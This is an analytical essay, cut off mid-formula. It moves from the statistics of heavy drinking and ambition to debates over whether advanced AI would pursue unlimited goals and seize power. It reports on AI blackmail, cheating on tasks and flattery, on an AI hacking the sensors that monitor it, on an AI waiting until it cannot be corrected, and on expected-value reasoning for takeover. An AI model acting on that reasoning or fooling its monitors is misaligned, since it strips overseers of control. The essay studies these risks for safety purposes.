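When Australians are ranked by how much they drink, those just above the middle had two or three drinks a week, and the heaviest 5% had about 55. Most Australians drink little, and the heaviest tenth drink most of the alcohol. The average person has 1.1 drinks a day, but if we picked drinks at random, the people drinking them would average at least 4.3 a day. The average per person is better for describing the population's habits, though a brewer would care more about the average per drink. The true gap between these averages could be even wider, because surveys usually miss much of the alcohol sold, and very heavy drinkers may be less likely to take part.

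Other countries show a similar pattern. Cook and colleagues report that the heaviest tenth drank 55% of the alcohol in the United States and 44% in Brazil. *Heavy drinking and contextual risk factors among adults in South Africa* puts the share at 70% for the top tenth of drinkers, excluding abstainers. *What would alcohol sales look like if excessive and problem drinkers drank in moderation?* reports that in England, the 4% of people who drank at harmful levels consumed 30% of the alcohol and provided 23% of the revenue. They paid less per drink than other people, but the industry still had a strong reason to keep them drinking.

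Researchers disagree about whether heavy drinkers are a separate group or the far end of a population whose drinking rises and falls together. The French demographer Sully Ledermann argued in the 1950s that drinking in a population always follows roughly the same lopsided distribution, with a long tail of heavy drinkers, so a country's average determines how many heavy drinkers it has. *Alcool, Alcoolisme, Aloolisation*, a summary of his book, notes that he found more deaths from cirrhosis in French regions where people drank more on average.

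If Ledermann was right, a rise in average drinking would multiply the number of heavy drinkers, much as rising average weight multiplied cases of severe obesity. If every Australian drank 50% more, the share of people in groups averaging more than four drinks a day would triple, from 5% to 15%. Swedish data support him. *To drink or not to drink* found that in years when more Swedes abstained, those who did drink also drank less, and the heaviest drinkers cut down most. But *Changes in self-reported alcohol consumption at high and low consumption* found that average drinking in Lithuania fell between 2015 and 2020 while the heaviest tenth drank more. The second survey came at the start of the pandemic, which may have affected people unevenly.

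People also differ in how strongly the same products affect them. Estimates from twin studies put the genetic share of variation in body mass index between 47% and 90%. Most people's moderation is therefore poor evidence about how the most susceptible person would behave, even with the same shops and prices.

### Whether ability brings restraint

Capable people in rich countries usually have less extreme habits than other people. We might expect the opposite if they pursued their desires more effectively, whatever those desires were. In 2021 about 3% of American adults with a graduate degree smoked, compared with about 31% of those whose highest qualification was a high-school equivalency certificate. In 2021–23 about 32% of American college graduates were obese, compared with about 45% of people with no education beyond high school. A 2021 survey by Common Sense Media found that teenagers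 from low-income homes spent about two hours a day more on screen entertainment than those from high-income homes.

Measured intelligence shows a more mixed pattern. Wraw, Der and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligence in youth and health behaviours in middle age*, followed 5,347 Americans who had taken an aptitude test in their teens or early twenties. For each standard deviation (about 15 IQ points) higher they had scored, the odds of smoking at around 50 were 40% lower. The odds of drinking heavily were 33% lower, although the odds of drinking any alcohol were 58% higher. The odds of snacking between meals were also higher, by 37%.

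None of these comparisons proves that ability causes restraint, because clever children also tend to have richer and better-educated parents. *The association between cognitive ability and body mass index* (Wright, Davies and Bann, 2023) addressed this problem by comparing 12,250 American siblings. Between families, people at the 75th percentile of ability had a body mass index 0.95 points lower than people at the 25th, or roughly 6 pounds for someone of average height. Between siblings, the same gap in ability went with a difference of only 0.06 points, which chance could easily explain. Errors in the ability tests would shrink the sibling difference somewhat, but family clearly accounts for much of the link between intelligence and weight.

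Education seems to have an effect of its own. Howe, Rasheed and colleagues (2023), in *Educational attainment, health outcomes and mortality*, compared siblings, who inherit their parents' genes at random. Siblings who inherited more of the genetic variants associated with long schooling smoked less and had a lower body mass index. This method, *Mendelian randomisation*, isolates the effect of schooling only if the variants affect health through schooling alone.

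That condition may fail if the variants also make people cleverer, so Sanderson, Davey Smith and colleagues (2019) separated the effects of education and cognitive ability in 120,050 British people in *Mendelian randomisation analysis of the effect of educational attainment and cognitive ability*. Each extra year of education reduced the chance of being a smoker by about 4 percentage points. Ability had no clear effect on current smoking once they accounted for education. It seemed to raise the chance of ever having smoked by about 12 percentage points per standard deviation, though the true figure could be from about 3 to 22.

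Sanderson and colleagues don't know why education helps, but suggest that educated people may know more about the harm, be more confident that they can quit, or have fewer friends who smoke. The history of smoking fits the idea that knowledge matters. Since the 1950s, when the evidence against cigarettes became strong, smoking has fallen much further in better-off groups than in poorer ones. Nicotine presumably affects graduates much as it affects anyone else, but they acted more successfully on their wish to stay healthy. Wealth by itself seems to do less, since large lottery prizes barely changed the Swedes' habits.

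### Wealth and influence

Some of the most capable people show no sign of stopping in their pursuit of money or power. Michael Norton, who has surveyed thousands of millionaires, told *The Atlantic* in 2018 that people at every level of wealth say they would need two or three times as much to be perfectly happy. Simon's rising aspiration level would predict this.

Several of the limits on other desires don't apply to wealth. People can only eat so much before they are full, and they only have so many hours to watch videos, but a fortune invested in shares can grow while its owner sleeps. Money also helps satisfy almost every other desire, so it remains useful as long as any of them is unsatisfied. A billionaire may want another billion to build rockets or cure malaria, and in that case the pursuit of money isn't evidence that people pursue a proxy for its own sake.

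Rank is even harder to satisfy. For someone who wants to be richer than their rivals, no fixed amount is enough, because the rivals can get richer too. Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked people at Harvard to choose between earning $50,000 where others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the lower income. High rank probably brought allies, mates and food in a small band of hunter-gatherers, but nobody there could outrank more than a few dozen people, while a modern executive can compete with people around the world.

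Lists of billionaires make it look more common than it is to keep accumulating wealth, because they leave out everyone who sold a business for five million dollars and retired. Even very rich people sometimes stop, as Chuck Feeney did. He made his fortune from duty-free shops, gave away about $8 billion and lived in a rented flat. But wealth, like alcohol consumption, is concentrated in a minority. The richest 1% of American households own about 30% of the country's household wealth, so people who keep accumulating have an effect on the economy far out of proportion to their number.

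Term limits offer a rare chance to see what people do when they are required to give up power. Versteeg and colleagues (2020) examined presidents around the world who had reached the end of their permitted time in office since 2000. At least a third tried to stay, for example by amending the constitution or finding a court that would reinterpret it. Some of the others may have wanted to leave anyway, but countries adopt term limits because they can't rely on presidents to leave voluntarily.

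## The argument that advanced AI will go to extremes

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) and its long online supplement that an advanced AI would be immoderate about at least one thing, and that this would be enough to kill everyone. Moderation about one thing doesn't guarantee moderation about another. Presidents who refuse to leave office have the same kind of brain as diners who refuse a second dessert. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that if anyone uses anything like current techniques to build a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

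Their argument has five steps:

1. Training strengthens whatever drives happen to produce good results, whether or not they match what the developers intended.
2. As the AI becomes more capable, it finds ways to satisfy those drives that no longer serve the developers' purpose.
3. At least one of its many drives has no upper limit, so it always has a use for more resources.
4. Restraint doesn't last, because companies have little reason to pay for it and a restrained AI could build an unrestrained one.
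5. A superintelligence could take whatever it wanted, and people would die as a side effect.

### Drives that happen to work

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels to explain where drives come from. Squirrels that hid nuts were slightly more likely to survive the winter, so squirrels evolved an urge to hide them. A squirrel could in theory hide nuts as part of a plan to leave descendants, but it would need to understand winter, hunger and mating. Its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any squirrel could have had a brain capable of that.

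An urge like this can be clumsy. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a few studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hid, apparently because they forgot where the nuts were. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignored leaks that researchers had made visible and silent.

AI training also selects for what works. *Gradient descent*, the standard method, repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network in whatever direction improves its score. A chatbot that wanted to help people and one that wanted people to call it helpful would get nearly the same score, so developers can't tell from the score which one they have. Yudkowsky and Soares think current chatbots have acquired something like an urge to flatter, though the evidence suggests that chatbots also pick up flattery by imitating their training examples.

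Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they object that gradient descent shapes a mind far more finely than evolution did. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network. They think gradient descent has more in common with upbringing than with evolution. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

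Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there is a difference but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they put the human genome at about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, over a thousand times as much. The genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous, so evolution produced people who, to some extent, really care about honesty. Gradient descent has room for a vast number of separate habits, so it could produce an AI that behaves honestly in every situation it met in training without caring about honesty.

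Finer control does help developers get the behaviour they reward, but it can't show which motive produces that behaviour. The example of upbringing also assumes a child who is disposed to absorb other people's morals. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that human kindness began as an accident. Our ancestors predicted one another by using their own brains as a model, which may be why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI has no body like ours, so it has to learn about our pain without having felt it.

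Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic at the time, points out in his review of the book's argument, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, that an AI does have one advantage over our ancestors. It learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human writing early in training, whereas our ancestors, as Pope noted, had no concept of genetic fitness. Understanding honesty doesn't make an AI care about it, but it does mean that training can target a concept the AI already has.

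The two sides also disagree about how to interpret AI misbehaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of case as signs of alien drives, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and chatbots encouraging users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human (Hitler, for instance, was a human being) and that it is rare.

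Blackmail and flattery aren't alien, but a human-like motive can still be dangerous in something very powerful. Some presidents, for example, have overstayed their terms. The rate of misbehaviour also depends on the situation, since models cheat much more often when a task is impossible. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI often count bad behaviour as evidence but not good behaviour. If a chatbot's threats are evidence that its goals are wrong, millions of uneventful conversations should count as evidence that its goals are roughly right.

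Yudkowsky and Soares discount those conversations because developers trained the chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could dismiss anyone's good behaviour in this way. A coworker who brings in cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody believes this without specific evidence. That is a fair reply about today's chatbots, but we trust the coworker partly because we have long experience of how people behave, and we have no experience of how a superintelligence behaves.

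### New abilities and new options

A drive can keep serving its purpose for a long time if the agent has no other way to satisfy it. The taste for sweetness did little harm until people could refine sugar. Similarly, a chatbot with a drive for approval can satisfy it only by pleasing its users, but it might find a more reliable source of approval if it could run its own factories. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in the book that an obedient AI could end up "inventing its own sucralose version of subservience".

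The philosopher Will MacAskill objected in a short review that developers can try to prevent this kind of divergence, which evolution did not do. They can watch an AI in many different environments, including ones designed to make it misbehave. They can also examine its network with tools that show part of what it is doing, and train it against seeking power, which evolution often favored.

Human history gives his view some support. Suppose a breeder had wanted to produce hunter-gatherers whose only desire was to have as many descendants as possible. By giving a few of them a supermarket and contraceptive pills, the breeder would have discovered most of the problem within years. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human preferences, also considers animal breeding a better comparison than natural selection. He thinks that people carefully bred to be friendly and to accept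 correction would probably stay that way across the full current range of human behaviour, and perhaps far beyond it.

Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, replied that MacAskill had left out much of the argument. He said the comparison with evolution shows only that the link between training and desires is complicated. The book's pessimistic conclusion also depends on the claim that some divergences are hard to find or fix. Some may appear only after the AI has learned and thought for a long time, reflected on its desires and tried to correct them, or built other AIs. The book accepts that only fools would cause a catastrophe if every problem appeared early and had an easy solution.

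Reflection has sometimes changed what people want in ways the breeder's test would miss. A few people have no children because philosophical arguments convinced them that it is wrong to bring anyone into the world. Giving a hunter-gatherer a pill would not have revealed this possibility, because the arguments took centuries to develop. Developers could test for similar changes by letting an AI think for a long time before release, but it might think longer, or about other things, once people are using it.

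Testing how an AI would use power is even harder. Developers can't put an AI in charge of the world to see what it does, and a very capable AI might recognize a simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the methods for controlling a superintelligence have to work the first time.

Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period instead. They compare an AI in that period to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. Developers could correct mistakes during this time, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This would work for any problem that becomes visible before an AI is too powerful to correct, but not for an AI that behaves well until then, either because it is waiting until it can't be corrected or because it hasn't yet developed the desire that will cause the trouble.

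### One desire without a limit

An AI with the wrong desires might still be harmless if a modest amount of resources satisfied them all. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they doubt this in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* Our desire for oxygen can be satisfied. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people who can breathe normally don't stockpile oxygen. The desire to improve the world is much harder to satisfy, because there is nearly always something left to improve. Someone with both desires can therefore nearly always use more resources, even when they have enough oxygen.

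This is true, but it leaves open how much an agent would risk to get more. Suppose an AI gets 100 points from fulfilling a satiable desire, which takes one unit of resources, and spends its remaining *r* units on an open-ended desire. In a mild version, the open-ended desire adds log₁₀(1 + *r*) points, so each tenfold increase in resources adds about one point. In a strong version, it adds *r* points. Either AI can cooperate with people and keep one unit, or try to seize a million and end up with nothing if it fails.

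| Open-ended desire | Points with 1 unit | Points with 1 million units | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 106 | More than 94% |
| Strong | 100 | 1,000,099 | More than 0.01% |

Neither AI is ever satisfied, but the one with the mild desire would try to seize the resources only if it were almost sure to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence would be almost sure to succeed, so even a mild desire would lead it to try.

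They describe other ways in which an AI might never be satisfied. An AI that wanted only to paint one car red could spend ever more energy checking that the car was red, and then build defences in case anyone tried to paint it blue. If it is already 99.9% sure that the car is red, further checking can raise its confidence by at most 0.1 percentage points. Most people check the stove only once or twice before leaving home because another check isn't worth the time, but an AI with nothing else to do wouldn't have that reason to stop.

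The argument also assumes that an AI will have many different drives, since each additional drive is another chance for one to be open-ended. Carlsmith notes that an AI with strange drives need not have many of them. It might care only about some odd version of its training reward, for example. Even satisfying most of an AI's desires won't necessarily make it safe. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* accepts that if an AI also wants to disempower its developers, meeting its easily satisfied desires could leave it free to concentrate on that.

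Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die because they would be in an AI's way. They point out that both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people care about them and hardly anyone wants them extinct. People also want land and wood, and they can take the chimpanzees' forest without giving up what they already have. Similarly, an AI that wanted the resources of a few solar systems would start with the Earth, and it might see people as a threat because they could build a rival AI. This argument requires the AI to care very little about people, because it would give up only a tiny fraction of what it could get by leaving them one planet.

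### The genie question

If moderate people would stay moderate when everything became easy, that would be evidence that a powerful agent can be moderate too. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares test this by asking people who say they have no vast ambitions to imagine finding a lamp containing a friendly genie. The genie reliably gives them what they really want and truthfully lists every side effect they didn't foresee, starting with those they would care about most. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether these people would consider having the genie wipe out malaria.

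Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and most people would ask a genie to end it if they found one. They do little about malaria now because it takes money, effort and expertise, and because an attempt might fail. A genie would remove these obstacles, so people who seem not to want large changes would turn out to want them when they are easy to make. Even without a genie, a superintelligence could make large changes with very little effort.

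Cost explains much of human restraint, but less of it for the desires behind most superstimuli. Large lottery prizes had little effect on how much Swedes smoked or drank, and most people watch little of the free pornography available. Someone with a genie might still eat only three chocolates. The genie question works because it asks how people want the world to be, and such wants aren't sated the way hunger is.

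Malaria is also an easy case because the job ends once the disease is gone, and almost nobody would object. To find out whether someone's ambition has a limit, we would have to keep offering wishes. Many people would go on to end cancer and poverty, but they might refuse to make everyone share their religion, even if they believed this would make the world better. They would refuse out of respect for other people's choices, which they would still have when a genie could grant any wish. The genie question therefore shows that some human ambitions go unseen because people lack the power to act on them, but not that lack of power is all that keeps people from going to extremes.

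### Lazy agents and tireless servants

Developers might try to make an AI safe by making it lazy, so that it did a good enough job and then stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to a person who hates doing more work than necessary. That person seems harmless until they see an easy way to create a servant who will do all their work forever and who isn't lazy. A lazy AI could likewise create another AI that isn't lazy, so its own laziness wouldn't keep people safe.

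Satisficing sets a minimum for how good an option must be but doesn't limit how drastic it can be. Simon's house seller, for example, accepts any offer that meets his minimum, whether the buyer will live in the house or demolish it. Similarly, even a satisficing AI that doesn't hate work has no reason to avoid building a harder-working AI if that is about as easy as doing the job itself. It might also change itself to "cure" its laziness. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in *Can we just make it lazy?* that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium."

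Some kinds of restraint would be harder to get around than laziness. People who approve of their own restraint sometimes use technology to strengthen it, for example by taking appetite-suppressing drugs or barring themselves from gambling sites. An AI that objected to anyone taking drastic action on its behalf would have a reason not to build a servant that would do so. Even a selfish AI might hesitate, since it would face the same problem its developers did, which is how to make something more capable than itself that shares its goals.

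Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training could produce lasting restraint of this kind. They imagine a large international project that penalises an AI for doing more than a task requires. They expect this training to produce only a "surface patch", which would fail once developers pushed the AI hard enough to cure cancer. In their view, a plan to push the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than a plan to push it only a little and never build anything that pushes harder.

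Their appeal to simplicity fits poorly with what they write about evolution. They argue that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does, which is why they don't expect AIs to acquire real friendliness. If gradient descent can produce a huge number of complicated habits, it might also produce complicated limits. They could answer that an AI would remove those limits if it later reflected on them and rewrote itself, but people who reflect on their own limits often decide to keep them.

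They also think companies have little reason to try, because customers don't want an AI that gives up early, and a company that sold one would lose business to a rival. Carlsmith takes this part of the argument more seriously than the idea that ambition will appear by accident. He agrees that companies will want AIs that pursue difficult goals over years, but sees no strong commercial demand for AIs that care about every galaxy for the rest of time. Companies also want AIs that follow instructions, including instructions to stop.

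Buyers may therefore prefer AIs that are both hard-working and obedient. A business that hires an AI to cut its costs wants it to search tirelessly for savings, but not to cancel the fire insurance. GPT-6 Astra kept to its authorised target much better than an earlier model, which suggests that developers can improve capability and this kind of restraint together. But good test results can't show what the AI would do if overstepping became much more rewarding.

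### Whether the argument condemns any change

The economist Robin Hanson objects that the argument also applies to human descendants. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that culture and selection will change what later generations want in ways we can't predict, and that those generations will be far more powerful than anyone who stays the same. By the same reasoning, they would kill the unchanged people and create a future without joy. Hanson argues that if we reject this conclusion about our descendants, we should also doubt it about AIs.

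Some people told him that AIs will change faster or that human desires are less flexible. He replied that culture also changes people quickly and makes them very flexible. He questioned whether all influence over AIs must come early, since people might have a long time to observe AIs and reward the ones that behave well.

A commenter on his post answered with an analogy to car engines. Most ways of putting iron together don't make a working engine, but engineers can improve one because they understand what they are changing. If someone altered the blueprint at random, the engine would fail. On this view, a good future comes about when people who enjoy life set out to create others who enjoy it too, and the danger is change that nobody directs.

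But nobody directed most of the past changes in human values either. A farmer from 1500 would find much of modern life wicked or baffling, but would recognise friendship, jokes and parents who love their children. Those changes did less damage than a random change would do to an engine, probably because the farmer's descendants inherited nearly the same brain, which limits how much culture can change their values. An AI doesn't inherit that brain, so Hanson's comparison is weaker for AIs than for people, though training on human writing gives them something in common with us.

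In another essay, Carlsmith takes Hanson's question further by examining an argument for value fragility called *extremal Goodhart*. Two similar sets of values agree about familiar options, but a hard search covers far more options, most of them unfamiliar. If the two sets stop agreeing there, the best option according to one may be no better than a random option according to the other. He quotes the writer Scott Alexander's comparison with the San Francisco area's trains. Several lines share the same track for many stops, so a passenger can take any of them, but the lines then separate and end up far apart.

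This argument also applies to people. Yudkowsky thinks that a future spent repeating the single best experience would be almost worthless, but some of Carlsmith's friends approve of such a future. If small differences in values are fatal, those friends, given the same power, would be as dangerous as a misaligned AI. Carlsmith expects many people to do much better than a misaligned AI would. Anyone who agrees with him has to explain why people can tolerate differences with each other but not with AIs, or how large a difference has to be before it matters.

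### Wrong values and reasons to seize power

Whether value fragility is true and whether an AI would have a reason to seize power are separate questions. In his review of the book, Carlsmith accepts value fragility for the sake of argument, at least for AIs that care about the long-term state of the world, but doubts that such AIs would necessarily take over.

An AI with perfect values could still take control because it expected to run the world better than people would. An AI could also have no wish to rule the world, even if its values would make its rule disastrous. Developers therefore don't need to get an AI's values exactly right if they can make one that reliably follows instructions and doesn't seek power, which Carlsmith considers an easier goal.

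He lists four things that determine whether an AI would try to seize power: how satisfied it is with the best it can get by cooperating, how much it wants the power, how strongly it objects to the methods required, and how much it wants to avoid failure. The earlier example left out only the objection to the methods. If either AI also lost 7 points for breaking a rule against taking power, the one with the mild open-ended desire would never try, because even certain success would leave it with 99 points, compared with 100 if it didn't try. The rule would barely affect the AI with the strong desire.

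Carlsmith hopes that AIs can follow rules in the way an honest person refuses to lie. Such a person may refuse to tell one lie now even if this means telling five later, because they aren't trying to minimise the total number of lies. An AI could treat instructions similarly, checking only whether its next action follows them. It would then let people shut it down when they asked, even though it could obey no further instructions. Its reasons for obeying might look strange to us and still be good enough. Image-recognition software makes mistakes that no person would make, yet people can rely on it for many purposes.

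A capable AI that works hard towards a goal will also have a reason to get around such rules. An AI that mustn't break the law, for example, will usually find it harder to make money, so it may look for something almost as profitable that its rules don't quite forbid. If an AI has only a few ways to seize power, developers may be able to block them or make each one too risky, but a superintelligence might have thousands, and its rules would have to exclude them all.

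Yudkowsky and Soares mostly have a superintelligence in mind, while Carlsmith is more concerned with the less powerful AIs that would come first and could help make later ones safe. He is more optimistic that such AIs would hold back, but he agrees that relying on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange drives would be extremely dangerous. If people do have to rely on them, he wants a quick move to a safer arrangement.

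## The argument that approximate values can be good enough

Carlsmith leaves open how far an AI's values can differ from people's before the difference becomes disastrous. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that the case for expecting disaster depends on this, and that nobody knows the answer. Developers will never align an AI perfectly, but they may not need to in order to avoid disaster.

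### How large an error is tolerable

People have different values, and Grace expects some differences to remain however long everyone thinks about them. Even one person could end up with different values depending on how their thinking went. Human values therefore cover a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fall within that region, a future shaped by the AI should be no worse for you, on average, than one shaped by another person.

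A second, larger region contains agents with bad values who behave well because it is in their interest. Most cruel people, for example, obey most laws. Grace accepts that this region is probably smaller for very capable AIs, which would have less to fear.

A future run by a random stranger may be a low standard. Grace concedes that such a future could be a huge loss for someone who thinks their own values would produce a far better one and who expected to influence at least a small part of it. Today, billions of other people limit what any one person can do, and even an AI with ordinary human values might rule badly without those limits.

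Grace also questions the usual example of value fragility, an AI that lacks only a dislike of repetition. Removing a value completely is a large error. An AI that learned from many examples would be more likely to give that dislike slightly too little weight, much as software that generates faces rarely leaves out the nose. She can't think of a set of values very close to a person's that an AI might plausibly learn from plenty of data and that would still be catastrophic.

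Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that some small errors are harmless. Let U be the true value of an outcome and U′ the value an AI gives it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. The AI chooses outcome *a*, which it rates highest, although outcome *b* is really the best. Then:

U(a) ≥ U′(a) − ε ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

If outcomes are worth between 0 and 100 points and the AI never misjudges an outcome's value by more than 3, the outcome it chooses is at most 6 points worse than the best one.

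Jenner and Treutlein worry about values that are nearly right in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few others. Their main example is an AI that hacks the sensors its developers use to monitor it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. Training that rewards whatever looks good to people would reward this too. Suppose an AI rates a million possible futures and makes only one mistake, which is to give a worthless future with hacked sensors the highest rating, 101 points. Its average error is about a ten-thousandth of a point, but if it searches all the futures for the highest rating, it will choose the worthless one.

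Ordinary disagreements between people are a poor guide to errors like this. Two people may disagree about how much justice matters compared with happiness, but both would reject the hacked sensors if they knew about them. Grace's argument is therefore convincing for errors that are small everywhere, but much less so for errors that are small only on average. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the intended values during training, since its real values could be almost anything.

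### Pursuing a goal without maximising it

The AI in this example chooses the worthless future because it compares every possibility and takes the one with the highest rating. Grace doubts that useful AIs have to work like that. Perfect maximisation would take an impossible amount of computing, so every real agent falls short of it, some much further than others. To keep a room at 68 degrees, a simple thermostat turns the heating on and off. One closer to a maximiser might also open the windows, and one closer still might build a mining empire to pay for controlling the temperature.

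Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to tidy, and it would never try to improve itself if none of its rules led it to think about doing so.

She expects many customers to prefer something closer to this robot than to a maximiser. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules over staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. If maximising a slightly wrong goal tends to end badly, it should also cause many smaller problems, which would give buyers a reason to choose a more predictable system.

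Some writers expect AIs to become maximisers anyway, because an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to correct them. Grace replies that a correction can fail. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, so it lowers its opinion of oranges to match pears. It now prefers bananas to oranges, and its preferences are still circular. She guesses that such failures are less common than real improvements, so the example shows only that the pressure towards consistency may be weak or act slowly.

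Jenner and Treutlein answer that it depends on how hard the task is. An AI can drive a car across town without inventing anything. But to do something nobody has managed, such as preventing all disease, an AI must find a new method, and they expect most such methods to involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes tasks harder. An AI that places election advertisements might be safe enough until the other party gets one too, because winning then takes something stronger.

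An unfamiliar route isn't necessarily dangerous, though. A new drug may work in a way no chemist would have guessed without causing a loss of control. Jenner and Treutlein agree that safe routes should exist, but say that developers don't know how to make an AI keep to them when the task is hard enough. The customers in Grace's argument would help only with the dangers they could see.

### Values that guide a search

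In their shard theory, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope offer a reason why people rarely choose anything like the future with hacked sensors. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, describes values as *shards*, which are influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. For example, if a friend smiles at your joke, the smile is rewarding, so your brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it. You then become more likely to joke or to seek out your friend in similar situations.

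In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner (2022) suggests that a liking for candy may consist of thousands of small rules, such as reaching for candy on seeing it, or planning to get some when hungry. Someone who lost the rule that makes their mouth water at the word "candy" would still like candy. On this view, nothing in the person's head rates every possible future by how much candy it contains, so they have no such rating to maximise.

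He compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, and the other cares only about how hard his mother thinks he is working. The second child has a reason to look for any trick that would impress her, and she can avoid being fooled only if she correctly judges every scheme he might think of. The first child has no reason to look for tricks, since fooling his mother wouldn't get any work done.

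Choosing the best-looking of many options tends to favour those that look better than they are, a problem called the *optimiser's curse*. Turner thinks it is usually mild for people. If he chooses between three research projects and happens to be grumpy when he considers the second, he may wrongly reject it. But he isn't searching through every possible project for the one that would mislead him most. Likewise, an AI that cared about what its sensors measure would not want to fool them.

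In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Pope makes the related point that people's values influence which plans occur to them, as well as which plan they choose. For example, someone wondering how to get a friend's mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters, not of an explosion that would also get her out by throwing her body clear.

Turner argues that people who understand their own impulses can steer away from the ones they reject. He imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If the man knows this, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the anger. The reader who never bought *World of Warcraft* for fear of becoming addicted did something similar.

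This account fits most users of superstimuli, who use whatever is available and don't look for the strongest version. It is less reassuring for companies like Facebook, where people with ordinary values ran a search that exploited users' weaknesses. An AI with decent values could set up a similar search, or its own training could be one.

Avoiding temptation isn't strong evidence for shard theory either, because an agent with one fixed goal would also avoid anything likely to change that goal. *Shard Theory*, a 2024 appraisal, found that the theory's emphasis on context resembles what psychologists know about conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences. For example, smokers who quit after reading about lung cancer changed a habit without first suffering the harm.

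Turner accepts that a superintelligence would kill everyone if it cared mainly about something irrelevant, such as paperclips, and not about people. If his argument that approximate values can be good enough is right, developers have to give an AI the right kinds of concern, but they don't need to define each one flawlessly.

### Addiction as a test

Addiction is a hard case for this view because many addicted people keep pursuing something they would rather not want. But some of the evidence about addiction fits the view well. Most soldiers who were addicted to heroin in Vietnam did not become addicted again after they left, and gamblers who bar themselves from betting sites are avoiding a situation they know is bad for them.

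But the man with the vacation home has an easy problem, because he starts outside the house, knows what happens there, and can live without going back. A smoker, by contrast, may want a cigarette at home, at work and on the bus. People with a strong craving can also plan very well to satisfy it, for example by hiding money or finding a new dealer. Turner says that values use the whole mind's ability to plan, and a craving the person rejects can apparently use it too.

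The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that craving is not irresistible, and distinguishes three kinds. Cues such as the sight of a lighter set off the first kind, and a person can often avoid them. In the second, the person wants the drug for a purpose, such as relief from misery, and avoiding a lighter doesn't relieve the misery. The third comes from an attachment to the drug. Only cue-induced craving closely resembles the vacation home example.

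An AI could therefore steer away from a bad impulse if it knew about the impulse, seldom encountered the trigger, and was acting on better values when it made the decision. Some impulses would not meet these conditions. A drive to score well, for example, might influence almost everything an AI did, because training had rewarded it in almost every task.

Doctors can also treat a craving by satisfying it more safely. Methadone and buprenorphine are opioids that reduce the craving for heroin without the same highs and lows. *People are dying because we misunderstand how those with addiction think* calls them the most effective medication-assisted treatments, although one American judge dismissed them as "crutches".

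### Giving an AI what it wants

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, published by Redwood Research in 2026, applies a similar idea to AIs, using an analogy to hunger. People evolved to feel hunger, which is compatible with being a good person. But almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to let people get food honestly. If an AI has an unintended desire that takes few resources to satisfy, developers could likewise satisfy it as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control.

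A desire for high scores might be easy to satisfy. Developers could give the AI a perfect score after every task without changing the deployed version. This would not work if the AI wanted high scores in order to gain long-term influence.

To find out how much is enough, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed benefit and a gamble. The gamble might be a 99% chance of whatever the AI wants most among the things developers can easily provide, with a 1% chance of a neutral outcome, such as receiving nothing. They would adjust the guaranteed benefit until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two. That benefit would then give the AI about 99% of what it could get, and the AI would have little reason to risk it for the rest.

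The same reasoning applies to an attempt to seize power. Count everything the AI wants as 1 and a failed attempt as 0. Let *s* be the share of its cheap desires that developers satisfy, and let *w* be the weight it gives to an ambitious desire that only success would satisfy. It gains by gambling only if its chance of success *p* is high enough:

p > s(1 − w)

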